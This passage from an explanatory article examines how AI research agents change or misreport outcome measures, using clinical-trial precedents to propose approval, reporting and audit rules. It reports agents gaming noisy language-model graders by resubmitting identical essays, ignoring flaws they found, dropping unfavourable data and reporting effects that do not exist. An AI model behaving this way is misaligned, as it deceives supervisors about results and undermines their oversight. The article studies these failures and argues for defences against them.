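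In the third run, the workers had to gather evidence and write an essay supporting a given position, and language models graded the drafts. The grades were erratic, and the same text received 5.75 once and 3.0 another time. The workers soon noticed and began resubmitting identical essays in the hope of a higher grade. After about 150 submissions, the essay had barely changed.

The researchers told the workers to stop and tried three ways of getting them back to work. First, they asked for new ideas, which led to slightly larger edits for a while. Then they changed the scoring weights. The workers figured out that half the score now came from a simulated debate, ran their own debates, found those noisy too and resumed resubmitting. Finally, the researchers supplied a draft that one of them had written. The workers submitted it, saw that it scored poorly and went back to resubmitting. A longer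 repeat with a different Claude model and no interventions produced the same behaviour. The researchers say that fixing the essay's conclusion in advance may have suggested to the workers that misrepresentation was acceptable.

### What an agent's own account is worth

The answers in these runs were surprisingly frank. The worker that admitted to gambling on noise incriminated itself, and its string of near-identical submissions confirmed the admission. A reassuring answer deserves less weight, because an agent that has lost track of its goal could give one sincerely and, as the researchers acknowledge, a model can lie when questioned.

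It is also unclear how much misconduct the questions miss. The researchers found the problems in the first run by looking at moments when the score dropped, which could not reveal a worker that misbehaved while scoring well. The second question may also influence the answer, because asking whether competition has changed a worker's behaviour suggests that it has. The scores are therefore most useful for deciding which parts of a long log a person should read. The questioning also turned up stretches of real research in the repeat of the essay run, which the researcher had written off entirely.

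### Why noticing does not ensure acting

In the Arcadia runs, the questions went to a copy of the conversation. This keeps the questioning from disturbing the work, but the working agent carries on as before, even when the copy answers candidly. Agents that identify a problem themselves often carry on too. In most of the AutoResearchEval runs, the agent identified a severe flaw during its own review but did not fix it.

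Park and Choi describe a more extreme case, from a consumer web service that ran an autonomous agent for six weeks. The agent's software accepted all 57 work cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. The agent recognised that it was making no progress, but the software rewarded new analysis and counted that recognition as new analysis. When the operators switched to a rule based on real-world results, the agent began releasing work in the next cycles. This was a single deployment with no comparison group, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't prove the cause.

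In the repeat of the essay run, one worker stopped resubmitting and began collecting data from an online forum after a restart cleared its context. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately went back to trying to raise its score. Clearing the context had returned it to the research but hadn't removed the incentive to score well. Wang and colleagues recommend restating the original question to the agent at regular intervals. This worker's behaviour suggests that doing so may help an agent that has forgotten its goal, but is unlikely to restrain one that has been told to maximise a score and can see an easier way to do it.

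The result of a check therefore has to control something the agent can't override. In the refusal study, the evaluation program could put the recorded verdict, a failure, at the top of the report and hold the report back until every difference from the record is explained. The agent could still argue that medicine is the more important measure, but the person reading that argument could see that the original outcome failed.

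## Which changes need a person's approval

An agent that notices a change to its measure has to decide whether to go ahead or ask first. Asking about every change would keep its supervisor answering questions throughout the run, but an agent that never asked could put the medical result at the top of its report without approval. Clinical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, and their answer depends mostly on what the people making the change knew at the time.

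### What the trial rules require

Drug regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States share a guideline on trial statistics called ICH E9, which the FDA published in the US as *International Conference on Harmonisation; Guidance on Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials; Availability* (1998). Under this guideline, the responsible staff, including the trial's statistician, should approve the protocol and any later amendment. In a confirmatory trial, they should also explain and document unavoidable changes and examine their effect. Exploratory trials can change more freely as results come in, but they cannot serve as formal proof that a drug works.

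A later addendum covers the estimand, the exact treatment effect a trial sets out to measure. Investigators who change the estimand should amend the protocol, according to ECA's *ICH E9 Addendum adopted*. The general rulebook for running trials is more recent, and its main part took effect in the EU on 23 July 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). The rulebook calls for traceable analyses and clear procedures for blinding and unblinding, according to SelectScience's summary, *International Council for Harmonization updates Good Clinical Practice guideline*.

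*When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation* (Evans, 2007) is the most practical guide to judging a particular change. Evans's main test is whether the decision was independent of the trial's own data. He suggests asking where the new information came from, whether anyone had reviewed interim results, and who made the decision. He considers the last question the most important because the obvious decision-makers are often unsuitable. Investigators may have noticed that some of their patients are improving, and a data monitoring committee, which reviews results during the trial, may know how the groups compare.

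Even results pooled across groups can reveal something about the difference between treatments. If 95% of patients across two equal groups respond, neither group's response rate can be below 90%, so the two rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. Evans therefore suggests an outside committee that has seen no data from the trial.

One trial Evans describes began without a primary outcome. It compared two cholesterol-lowering regimens after bypass surgery, and the scans that would be used to compare them were not due for five years. The investigators chose an outcome during that time, before there were any results that could have influenced them. Evans doesn't recommend this as a general practice, but the trial shows that an outcome chosen after a study starts can still be independent of its results.

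He also describes the reverse problem, a promising result on the wrong measure. Interim data from the Physicians' Health Study suggested that aspirin was unlikely to reduce deaths overall but did reduce heart attacks. The FDA did not approve aspirin for preventing heart attacks, because heart attacks were not the prespecified primary outcome. The medical result in the refusal study is similar.

### ACTT-1: a change made without seeing results

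ACTT-1 tested the antiviral drug remdesivir in adults in hospital with Covid-19. It began recruiting in February 2020, when doctors knew little about how long the illness lasted. The original primary outcome was each patient's condition on day 15, rated on a scale from death to normal activity at home. *Efficacy and harms of remdesivir for the treatment of COVID-19* traces the registry history, including a revision on 20 March that expanded the scale from seven points to eight.

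Two days later, the trial's statisticians proposed measuring how many days patients took to recover, over a 28-day period. Recovery meant leaving hospital or staying only for infection control. Reports from outside the trial had suggested that Covid-19 lasted longer than doctors first thought, and a measure taken on a single day can miss a benefit that appears a few days later. When the statisticians proposed the change, the trial had enrolled 72 patients. They did not know who was receiving the drug, had seen no outcome data, and had no interim analysis to consult. The investigators finalised the amendment on 2 April, the date on the third version of NIAID's protocol, *Adaptive COVID-19 Treatment Trial (ACTT)* (2020). The monitoring board reviewed results on 27 April.

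This change passes all of Evans's tests. Readers have to rely on the investigators' account of what the statisticians knew, but they can check that the amendment came 25 days before the board's review.

Patients on remdesivir recovered in a median of 10 days, against 15 on placebo, according to *Remdesivir for the treatment of Covid-19*, the trial's final report. Their recovery rate was about 29% higher (rate ratio 1.29). The investigators had kept the original outcome as the main secondary one, and it also favoured the drug, with 1.5 times the odds of being in a better category on day 15 (95% interval 1.2 to 1.9). The trial would therefore have succeeded on either measure. The change would have been just as legitimate if the day-15 result had been negative, because nobody could have known that result when the change was made.

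The statistics become harder if investigators have already checked the original outcome. Yarahmadi, Dodd and colleagues (2025), in *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint*, consider trials that stop early when the original outcome looks good enough. That good result is often partly luck, which tends to inflate the new outcome too if the two are correlated. In their simulated example, the trial stopped at the third of five planned analyses, and the correlation between the two test statistics was about 0.7. The new outcome then needed a standardised score of 2.09 to count as significant, instead of the usual 1.96. An agent that stops when its recorded metric looks good has the same problem, even if its reason for changing the metric comes from outside the run.

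### Changes based on pooled results

Some trials change their outcome because too few patients have died or fallen ill for the planned test to reliably detect an effect. CAPRICORN, a trial of the heart drug carvedilol, originally had death from any cause as its primary outcome. During a masked analysis, the monitoring board saw that fewer patients were dying than expected. The steering committee then added a second primary outcome, death or admission to hospital for heart disease. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to the trial reporting guideline, uses the trial's explanation of this change as an example of how to report one.

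The committee also offset the extra chance of success by dividing the 5% error rate between the two outcomes. *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* gives the split as 0.045 for the new outcome and 0.005 for deaths alone. A mortality result with p = 0.03 would have met the original criterion but missed the 0.005 threshold, so the change could have lost the trial a success as easily as gained it one.

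The same review describes a leukaemia trial whose investigators replaced the rate of complete remission with the time until the disease progressed. They said they did this because the response rate was significantly lower in one of the two treatment groups. That reason depends on results by group, so the decision was not independent of the data.

Investigators can also authorise a change in advance. The 2012 protocol for ISCHEMIA, a seven-year heart trial, allowed an independent panel to extend the follow-up or change the primary outcome if pooled event rates were low. In January 2018, eleven months before the trial was expected to end, its registry entry changed from a two-part outcome to a five-part one. The full protocol became public only the following month. *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial* argues against the change because longer follow-up would have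 improved precision while keeping the original hypothesis.

For an agent testing a model, the equivalent of longer follow-up is running more test prompts, which is usually easy. A record can provide for this by stating when to add prompts and how many, such as 1,000 more if the two models together refuse fewer than 80 times. A clause that only permits a new outcome leaves open the important choice of which outcome to use.

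### PACE: a looser definition of recovery

The PACE trial compared four treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome in 641 patients. One group received specialist medical care alone. Each of the other three also received cognitive behaviour therapy (CBT), graded exercise therapy or adaptive pacing therapy, in which patients match their activity to their available energy. Patients necessarily knew which therapy they were having. The 2007 protocol defined recovery, a secondary outcome. *Recovery from chronic fatigue syndrome after treatments given in the PACE trial* (White, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2013) used a definition that was easier to meet.

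| Criterion | Protocol | 2013 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Physical function, from 0 to 100 (higher is better) | 85 or more | 60 or more |
| Fatigue questionnaire, 11 items | At most 3 items worse than before the illness | Total of 18 or less out of 33 |
| Patient's rating of overall health | "Very much better" | "Much better" or "very much better" |
| Diagnosis | Meets none of three definitions of the illness | No longer meets the definition used for trial entry |

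The new recovery thresholds overlapped with the ones for entering the trial. Patients could join with a physical function score of 65 or less, so someone who scored 60 at both the start and the end would meet that part of the recovery definition. On the fatigue scale, a patient who answered "more than usual" to seven items (2 points each) and "no more than usual" to the other four (1 point each) would score 18, which met the new threshold. Answering "more than usual" to six items had been enough for entry. Such patients would still have needed to meet the other criteria, including feeling much better overall, to count as recovered.

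In *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome*, Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues (2018) obtained trial data released under freedom of information law and applied a definition very close to the protocol's.

| Group | 2013 definition | Protocol definition, patients with data | Protocol definition, missing patients counted as not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBT | 22% | 8% | 7% |
| Graded exercise | 22% | 5% | 4% |
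| Specialist care alone | 7% | 3% | 3% |
| Significant difference? | Yes (p ≤ 0.001) | No (p = 0.10) | No (p = 0.14) |

The first two columns of figures are the fairer comparison because both leave out patients with missing data. Adaptive pacing, at 8%, did about as well as specialist care alone under the 2013 definition.

White and colleagues gave reasons for each change. The old physical function threshold would have put about half of working-age adults outside the normal range, so they replaced it with the population mean minus one standard deviation (84 − 24 = 60). For the fatigue scale, a larger survey had appeared, with a mean of 14.2 and a standard deviation of 4.6. They set the limit at 18, the highest whole number below the mean plus one standard deviation (14.2 + 4.6 = 18.8).

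Wilshire and colleagues reply that the reference samples included very old and chronically ill people. The physical function scores were also heavily skewed, with a median of 100 among healthy adults under 60. Subtracting a standard deviation from the mean is a poor way to find the normal range when most people score at the top of the scale. This is a strong objection to the threshold of 60, though it does not show that 85 was right.

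The investigators replied in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome* (Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder, 2019). They say that they specified the recovery definitions before the analysis and that no definition is generally accepted. They prefer the one they used because its recovery rates fit earlier research and their clinical experience. They add that even under the protocol's definition, recovery was about twice as common with CBT and graded exercise, but that the low recovery rates under that definition made a significant difference hard to find.

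The last point is fair, because with about 160 patients per group, a difference between 7% and 3% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 9 points, so the reanalysis doesn't show that CBT has no effect on recovery. But preferring a definition because it gives the expected rates comes close to choosing it by its results.

The investigators also changed the trial's primary outcome. In May 2010, after data collection had ended, they replaced the protocol's count of patients who improved by a set amount with average fatigue and function scores. Sharpe and colleagues describe this as a change of scoring that the steering and monitoring committees approved before anyone analysed the data. Under the original measure, 20% of CBT patients and 21% of exercise patients improved, against 10% with specialist care alone (p = 0.015 and p = 0.010). After correction for multiple tests, both results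 meet the cut-off Sharpe and colleagues favour (0.05 divided by two comparisons, or 0.025), but neither meets the cut-off based on the protocol's six comparisons (0.008).

For the recovery definition, Wilshire and colleagues found no published evidence of committee approval and no date for the decision. "Before the analysis" is also a weaker assurance than "blinded". The 2013 paper based its hypothesis on the main results, which were already public and included both scales used to define recovery. A reader therefore cannot rule out that results guided the new thresholds, though none of this proves they did.

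Wilshire and Kindlon (2019), in *Response*, say the dispute arises because the investigators treat a protocol as a preliminary plan and the critics treat it as a contract. Treating the protocol as a strict contract would have ruled out the sensible change in ACTT-1, but allowing revisions at any time would permit almost any change.

### A rule for agents

Whether a change needs a person's approval depends on whether it alters what the study's verdict means and whether results could have influenced the decision to make it. Some changes affect the numbers behind a verdict without altering the research question, so the rule needs a middle category.

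| Effect of the change | Results could not have influenced it | Results could have influenced it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the verdict alone | Proceed and log | Proceed and disclose |
| Affects the numbers, but not the question | Proceed and disclose | Stop and obtain sign-off |
| Alters what the verdict means | Stop and obtain sign-off | Stop and obtain sign-off |

An agent logs a change by recording it in the run's files and discloses it by stating it in the report. When the agent has to stop, it holds off only on the change and can keep working with the originally recorded outcome while it waits. A new question needs sign-off even when nobody has seen results, because the supervisor asked for an answer to the old one. ACTT-1's statisticians went through a formal amendment even though they were blinded.

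Applied to the refusal study, the rule gives these answers:

| Change | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run the scoring script on a faster machine, after confirming identical output | Log | Nothing in the verdict changes |
| Back up the training run more often | Log | The final checkpoint is the same |
| Remove 40 mislabelled prompts found before any results | Disclose | The question is the same and no score could have guided the choice |
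| Fix a crash on empty replies before scoring | Disclose | The script now does what the record describes |
| Add a breakdown by prompt length after seeing scores | Disclose | It is exploratory and leaves the verdict alone |
| Remove mislabelled prompts after seeing scores | Stop | The scores could have guided the search |
| Train for 3,000 steps instead of 2,000 | Stop | The study would test a different amount of training |
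| Replace a grader model that its provider has withdrawn | Stop | The new grader may define a refusal differently |
| Lower the threshold from 3 points to 2 | Stop | A success would mean less |
| Make the medical prompts the main result | Stop | The question changes, and the scores suggested it |

Suppose the 40 mislabelled prompts are requests for dangerous help. The record allows no exclusions, but it also describes the test prompts as harmless, so removing these brings the test closer to what the supervisor intended. With 960 prompts left, a 3-point fall requires a net improvement of 29 prompts instead of 30. If removing them left no prompts on some topic, the study would no longer cover everything specified in the record, and the agent should ask.

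The same removal is much riskier after scoring. Suppose the old model alone refuses 45 of the 1,000 prompts and the new model alone refuses 18. The refusal rate falls by 2.7 points, too little for the study to succeed. The agent then inspects those 18 prompts and finds that four are mislabelled. Without them, the fall is 31 out of 996, or 3.1 points, and the study succeeds. The four corrections may all be right, but the agent looked for errors only where finding them would help. A fair check would cover all 1,000 prompts and hide the models' answers from the checker.

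A finding is still exploratory if results guided the choice of outcome, even when a supervisor approves the change. If the supervisor agrees that medicine deserves attention, the agent still needs new medical prompts to test the claim. Evans allows something similar in very large trials, where investigators use a first stage to choose the outcome and then test it only on data collected afterwards.

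### Hard cases

A broken metric can justify a change at any stage. For example, a grading script might count every answer containing "I'm sorry" as a refusal, including one that sympathises with a sick user and then helps. An agent that finds this fault on development data before scoring can fix the script and disclose the repair. If it finds the fault after a disappointing score, it should ask its supervisor before changing the script. The supervisor can judge the fault from a description and a few examples, without knowing how the correction would change the result.

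A saturated metric leaves no room for scores to improve. If the old model refuses only 2% of harmless prompts, no training change can lower the rate by 3 points. The agent should score the old model first, because it can't learn the effect of the training from that score, and then ask for a harder test before scoring the new model. It must not build that test from the prompts the old model happened to refuse. The old model's recorded refusal rate on those prompts would be 100%, so even an identical model whose answers vary by chance would appear to improve. Harder tests can still guide development in the meantime, as they did in one of the Arcadia Impact runs.

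Sometimes the task is impossible as specified, for instance because the base model is no longer available. The agent should then report that it could not do the study. Using another model would be a new study, which the supervisor may not want. The supervisor's instructions also have to allow for such a report. The agent that failed to build a detector, and then claimed that none could exist, had instructions that required a paper.

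An agent should ask about an ambiguous instruction if its readings could produce different verdicts. For example, "Reduce refusals by 3%" could mean 3% of the current rate or 3 percentage points. If nobody answers before scoring, the agent can write the stricter reading into a dated note, follow it and disclose the choice. Once it has seen the scores, it should give the verdict under both readings and let the supervisor choose.

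### What asking costs

Each request for approval takes a supervisor's time and may hold up a run overnight. Frequent requests also make each one less useful, because people who have approved twenty trivial changes are likely to approve the next one without reading it. Still, disclosing every change and letting readers judge is not enough, because disclosure comes at the end, when fixing a study may mean repeating it, and a reader in a hurry may see only the headline.

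A rough calculation shows the trade-off. Let p be the chance that a change would mislead, d the chance that the supervisor would catch it, C the cost of a false success and c the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile when:

p × d × C > c

Suppose that a request for approval takes 2 hours and a false success wastes 100 hours of later work. A careful supervisor who catches 80% of bad changes should want to hear about any change with more than a 2.5% chance of producing a false success. If the supervisor starts approving requests out of habit and catches only 20%, that threshold rises to 10%. Sending fewer trivial requests makes the important ones more valuable, which is the main reason to let agents log or disclose most changes without asking first.

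A supervisor who has followed the run may also have seen the scores or formed an impression of them. Evans doubts that sponsors and investigators are suitable judges for the same reason. Someone who knows nothing about the results is better suited to judge a change that could reverse the study's conclusion.

The experiments on research agents described earlier show little about how often agents would ask for approval, because the AutoResearchEval agents had nobody to ask and the agent in the Amazon runs had no permission to change the evaluation. A supervisor could measure this by planting a fault in the test data, giving the agent a way to ask, and counting how often it asks before making a change.

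## Asking for approval and reporting the change

A supervisor who is asked to approve a change has to rely on what the agent writes down, and clinical trials show how much such records can leave out. *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials* (Mott, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 British trials paid for by a public research funder. It counted 846 changes of method after ethics approval and found a stated reason for only 204. The most common reason was that an oversight committee had recommended the change, so the reader learns who wanted it but not why. Some entries, such as "Update to Eligibility Criteria", didn't even state what had changed.

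### What a request should contain

A request to change an outcome should give the supervisor enough information to decide without searching the logs. It should quote the original outcome next to the proposed one, because a phrase like "refined the metric" can hide a lower threshold. It should give the reason for the change, when the agent found the problem, which results it had seen by then, and how many alternatives it had tried. It should also state the verdict under the original outcome, so the supervisor knows whether the change would turn a failure into a success.

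The reason for the change is the easiest part to write badly. A good reason explains what is wrong with the original measure; arguing that the new measure is also important isn't enough. *When and how to deviate from a preregistration* (2024) advises researchers to consider how a deviation affects the severity of the test, meaning roughly how likely a false claim would be to fail it. Repairing a grader that counts every apology as a refusal doesn't necessarily make the test easier to pass, but switching to whichever of five topics shows the best result does, because it gives a useless training change five chances to look successful.

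### Keeping the supervisor blinded

A supervisor who learns that the study has failed, but would succeed under the new wording, is no longer blinded and may be tempted to approve the change. Without that information, though, the supervisor can't tell how much the change would help the agent's case. Trials face the same difficulty. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* notes that some trials allow an independent monitoring committee to recommend changes after seeing unblinded data, but it treats changing an outcome on that basis as much more problematic, unless the trial was designed to adapt that way.

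One solution is a two-stage request. The agent first sends only the original wording, the proposed wording and the reason for the change. The supervisor writes down an answer as if the study had not yet begun, and the software then releases the results and the details of how the agent reached them. At that point the supervisor can withdraw an approval or attach conditions to it, but can't turn a refusal into an approval, because this is the only new information.

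This procedure should work well for the faulty grader, which a supervisor can judge without seeing any scores. It works less well for the medical prompts, because proposing them hints that they did well. The agent could instead list all five topics and ask which, if any, the supervisor would have chosen as the main outcome. If the supervisor has been watching the scores, someone else should answer the first stage. The procedure is a suggestion and still needs testing.

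### While the agent waits

While it waits, the agent can finish the original analysis, which the supervisor will need either way. It should also save its state, including both models, their answers, the scores, the scoring script and the draft, in case the software restarts during a long wait. It must not do anything that would rule out either decision, such as overwriting the original scores.

Silence doesn't count as approval. If the software approved every request that went unanswered for 12 hours, an agent could get any change approved by asking on a Friday evening. The request should have a deadline, after which the agent reports the original outcome and lists the request as unanswered.

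If the supervisor refuses, the agent reports the original outcome and keeps the request and the answer in the run's files. It can explain in the report why it disagrees, but it shouldn't send the same request again in different words. If a supervisor rejects a weak request 90% of the time and judges each version independently, the chance of approving at least one of five versions is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The agent should ask again only if it has new information that doesn't come from the scores, such as a notice from the grader's provider about a fault.

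### The request for the medical subgroup

In the invented study, the agent wants to make the medical prompts the main result. It would send the supervisor the first three entries of the request below before sending the rest.

| Stage | Item | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original wording | Refusal rate: refused prompts divided by 1,000. Success is a measured fall of at least 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval that excludes zero. |
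| 1 | Proposed wording | Refusal rate on medical prompts: refused medical prompts divided by 200. The success criterion stays the same. |
| 1 | Reason | Wrongful refusals probably do more harm in medicine than in the other topics. The original measure has no known fault. |
| 2 | When the issue arose | 9 June 2026, while drafting the report. The outcome record dates from 1 June. |
| 2 | Results seen | All scores, including the rate in each topic. |
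| 2 | Alternatives tried | Five topics, plus a larger medical group that included 15 chemistry prompts about medicines. |
| 2 | Verdict if nothing changes | Failure. The rate fell by 1.1 points (95% interval −0.6 to 2.8). |
| 2 | Verdict under the proposal | Success. The rate fell by 4.0 points (0.1 to 7.9). On the other 800 prompts it fell by 0.4 points (−1.5 to 2.3). |

The supervisor should refuse at the first stage. The agent's stated reason does not involve a fault in the original measure, and the agent could have given that reason on 1 June. The second stage strengthens the case for refusing, because the agent had seen every score and the training change made almost no difference outside medicine.

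The supervisor can still approve a new study with its own outcome record. A second set of 200 medical prompts would be too small, because even if the true fall is 4 points, the study would fail about half the time. With 1,000 fresh medical prompts it would succeed nearly nine times in ten. The true fall is probably smaller than 4 points, though, since the agent picked the best of five topics.

The final report should carry these two sentences, in the abstract as well as the results:

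> The training change did not meet the success criterion. The refusal rate on 1,000 harmless prompts fell by 1.1 percentage points (95% interval −0.6 to 2.8), but the outcome record required a fall of at least 3 points with an interval that excludes zero. In an exploratory comparison of five topics, refusals on the 200 medical prompts fell by 4.0 points (95% interval 0.1 to 7.9, not adjusted for the number of topics). The agent singled out this topic after seeing the scores, so the finding needs to be tested again on new medical prompts.

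A reader who stops after the first sentence has the right verdict. The second preserves a lead that may turn out to be real.

### What CONSORT 2025 asks authors to report

The COMPare team judged trials by the 2010 version of CONSORT, the reporting guideline for trials. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) replaced that version and completely revised the item on changes. Authors must now report important changes made after the trial began, including "any outcomes or analyses that were not prespecified, with reason". According to the accompanying explanation, authors should also report when each change was made, because a change made after unblinding may carry a different risk of bias from one made before it.

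Other checklist items require authors to define the prespecified outcomes, give a result for every primary and secondary outcome, and label additional analyses as prespecified or post hoc. Authors who follow all of these can't demote a disappointing primary outcome and omit its result.

In one of the guideline's examples, the investigators in a pair of eczema trials had planned to detect a difference of 3 points on a symptom scale, but outside research suggested that smaller differences could matter. They changed the target to 2.5 points and raised the planned number of participants from 200 to 303 per trial. The example includes the old and new values, the reason and the consequence, but not the date, although the guideline's explanation recommends reporting the timing. An agent's report should include the date. It should also name whoever approved the change, although the CONSORT item doesn't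 require this.

### How registries keep old versions

A disclosed change is easier to check if the original text survives. The World Health Organization's *Registry criteria* (2009) require registries in its network to keep a public audit trail of changes and forbid them to remove a trial. ClinicalTrials.gov added a Record History tab to the test version of its new site in December 2022, according to its *What's New* page. A trial's history can be long, with a median of 11 versions per entry in the sample that Ying and colleagues used to test their language-model checker.

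Even when a registry keeps earlier versions of an entry, researchers often don't report what changed. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) examined a sample of 292 trials at German university medical centres. The primary outcome changed at some stage in 161 of them, but only two of the papers disclosed it. In 41 trials, the paper matched the latest registry entry, so only the entry's history revealed the change. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* found better reporting in early COVID-19 trials, where researchers gave reasons for 8 of 19 registry changes.

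Registries also miss changes that appear elsewhere. Of the 190 outcome changes that Mott and colleagues found, 74% appeared in the trial's final report but only 33% in its registry entry. WHO guidance from 2025 partly addresses this by asking registries to make clear "which outcomes were not pre-specified and why the change was made" (quoted in TranspariMED's *New WHO rules*). TranspariMED, which campaigns for open trial results, objects that WHO has committed no money to the upgrades and made nobody clearly accountable for them.

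Agents could adopt a simple rule from *Update your preregistration*, guidance from the psychology research archive PsychArchives. Researchers who haven't yet had access to the data can file a new version of the plan with a new timestamp, and the old version stays in the record. Researchers who have already written up the study report a deviation instead. An agent could use the first score as the dividing line. An approved change made before scoring would become version 2 of the outcome record, while a later change would be reported in a separate note, with version 1 still in force.

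### Meta's experimentation agent

CONSORT relies on authors to comply and editors to check, and COMPare found that journals endorsing it often let undeclared changes through. Software can enforce reporting rules more strictly. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, by Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, describes an agent that Meta's staff use to analyse A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. A language model decides which analyses to run, but fixed code calculates every number in the report's tables and figures. If a required section is empty, or a table or figure can't be traced to the output of an analysis tool, a separate report tool blocks the report and the agent has to repair it.

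This made reports more consistent. In a comparison on the three most-used kinds of report, matching sections were more alike across repeated requests than when the agent wrote freely. But consistent reports aren't necessarily honest, since they could leave out the same bad result every morning. The agent's answers were less often correct when it answered questions on a forum, with no template and no output to cite. Daley and colleagues call this the clearest evidence that the report rules work, though the forum questions may also have been harder.

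A similar tool would suit the refusal study. It could require a section on the recorded outcome, accept only the result calculated on all 1,000 prompts, and label anything outside the record's primary outcome as secondary or exploratory. It could also reject a changed criterion unless the agent supplied a signed approval. Building these rules into the tool is safer than putting them in the agent's instructions. Meta's agent loads its instructions selectively, and no error appears when it fails to load one and so doesn't follow it.

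Such a tool can't detect why an agent chose a measure. If the outcome record had been vague and the agent had picked medicine after comparing all five topics, the tool would still pass the report as long as every section was filled in and every number was traceable. Meta's tool has the same weakness, because the approved code can also produce a table that covers only the favourable days of an experiment.

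In a number of sessions at Meta, the agent recommended dropping readings from unfavourable days. Users sometimes encouraged this, for instance by asking whether any seven-day period showed a significant result. In a four-week experiment on a change that has no effect, checking each of the four weeks gives a 9.6% chance that at least one shows a significant improvement, if the weeks are independent. Checking all 22 possible seven-day periods raises the chance further. A sign-off rule offers little protection if the person who can approve a change to the analysis is the one asking for it.

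Excluding certain days can still be right. In another investigation, the same agent found in ten minutes that a metric was being counted twice on days when the experiment's versions rotated. That error would justify correcting or excluding all the affected days, whichever version they favoured. An agent that only looked for reasons to remove one inconvenient day would leave the same error in the others.

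The team now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time periods to find a significant result, exclusions added afterwards, and experiments that someone extended after seeing the results. Users may still look anywhere when debugging, but a decision to launch a product should rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration fixed beforehand. Daley and colleagues don't report how many bad sessions the audit catches or whether the behaviour has become less common. Because the audit covers only completed sessions, it may find a problem after someone has acted on the result.

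## Checking a finished run for unreported changes

Meta's team audits sessions after they end, and a reviewer of any research agent can do the same. The auditors of clinical trials could only compare a plan with a paper, but this reviewer can also read the agent's code and logs and run the agent again.

### The reviewer's procedure

Suppose the agent in the refusal study never asked for approval. Its report opens with the claim that the training change cut wrongful refusals on medical prompts by 4.2 percentage points, but omits the recorded criterion. A reviewer who took no part in the run could check the report in five steps.

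| Step | What the reviewer does | What turns up in the refusal study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obtains the outcome record, report, code and logs, if possible from storage the agent can't edit | One version of the record, dated 1 June, and no approved change |
| 2 | Compares the record with the report, part by part | The recorded outcome covers 1,000 prompts, but the main claim covers only medical ones |
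| 3 | Lists every measure the agent computed | Eight results: the overall rate, five topics, an enlarged medical group and the 500 harmful prompts |
| 4 | Finds when each result first appeared | The agent saw every topic's score on 8 June and first made medicine the main result on 9 June |
| 5 | Traces the headline number to the run and file that produced it | The 4.2 comes from a net fall of 9 refusals in 215 prompts, but the record has 200 medical prompts |

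The reviewer can now report an undisclosed switch without guessing at the agent's motives.

The third step takes the most care, because agents try many analyses without saving the code. In *Inference after coding agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich had an agent analyse a well-known dataset on minimum wages about 3,000 times. In 97.9% of those runs, the agent tried at least one analysis before saving any script, so a reviewer who read only the saved scripts would miss some results. In about a quarter of the runs, the agent edited its final script after it had started writing the report, so an early draft can contain a number that the final code no longer produces.

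A log of the agent's actions is also better evidence than the agent's comments about them. On another dataset, an agent described its extra regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". It then chose one of six outcomes because that one had "the clearest negative estimate".

AI agents are easier to audit than human teams. An agent's software can log each command with its output, while human teams rarely record every analysis they tried and dropped. A reviewer can also reset an agent and give it different data, but people can't forget a result in order to choose again. Luo and colleagues found that logs and code reveal much more than the paper alone. But some providers release only summaries of a model's reasoning, so an agent may compare results in text that the reviewer can't read. Rerunning the agent on different data avoids this problem, because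 the reviewer only has to observe what the agent chooses.

### Replaying the agent

Even a complete log can't show what the agent would have reported if the results had been different. Gunsilius and colleagues estimate this by replaying the agent on other versions of the data.

They first measured how often agents report effects that don't exist. They simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured at two times, and set the programme's effect on every outcome to zero. They asked four agents for a "compelling, defensible finding" and encouraged them to explore the data. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%. Someone who tested 18 independent outcomes and reported the best would get a false positive about 60% of the time, as calculated earlier. Three of the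 agents exceeded that rate, probably because they could also vary the subgroup and the regression. The prompt encouraged a positive finding, so these rates don't show what the same agents would do with a neutral question.

To replay a run, a reviewer would:

1. Draw random subsamples of the original data and run the agent's final code on each.
2. Sort them into favourable subsamples, where the code gives a p-value no higher than the reported one, and unfavourable ones.
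3. Give fresh copies of the agent the original prompt and one subsample each.
4. Count how often the copies choose the original analysis in each group.

An agent that picked its analysis for reasons unrelated to the result will choose it about equally often in both groups. The subsamples have to look like ordinary data, though. In early experiments, agents noticed that the sample size in the data's description didn't match the file and spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile the two, so Gunsilius and colleagues changed the description too. They also drew each subsample without repeats, because an agent might react to duplicate records.

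### Correcting the p-value

Replay also yields a corrected p-value. Let p be the value the agent reported, and call a dataset favourable if the same analysis gives p or less on it. The selection multiplier, λ, compares two probabilities:

λ = P(agent selects the analysis, given favourable data) / P(agent selects the analysis)

If there is no real effect and the analysis was fixed in advance, the data will be favourable with probability p. But readers only see the analysis when the agent has selected it, so they need the probability of favourable data in those cases. Bayes' rule gives it:

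P(favourable, given selected) = P(favourable) × P(selected, given favourable) / P(selected) = p × λ

The corrected p-value is therefore λp.

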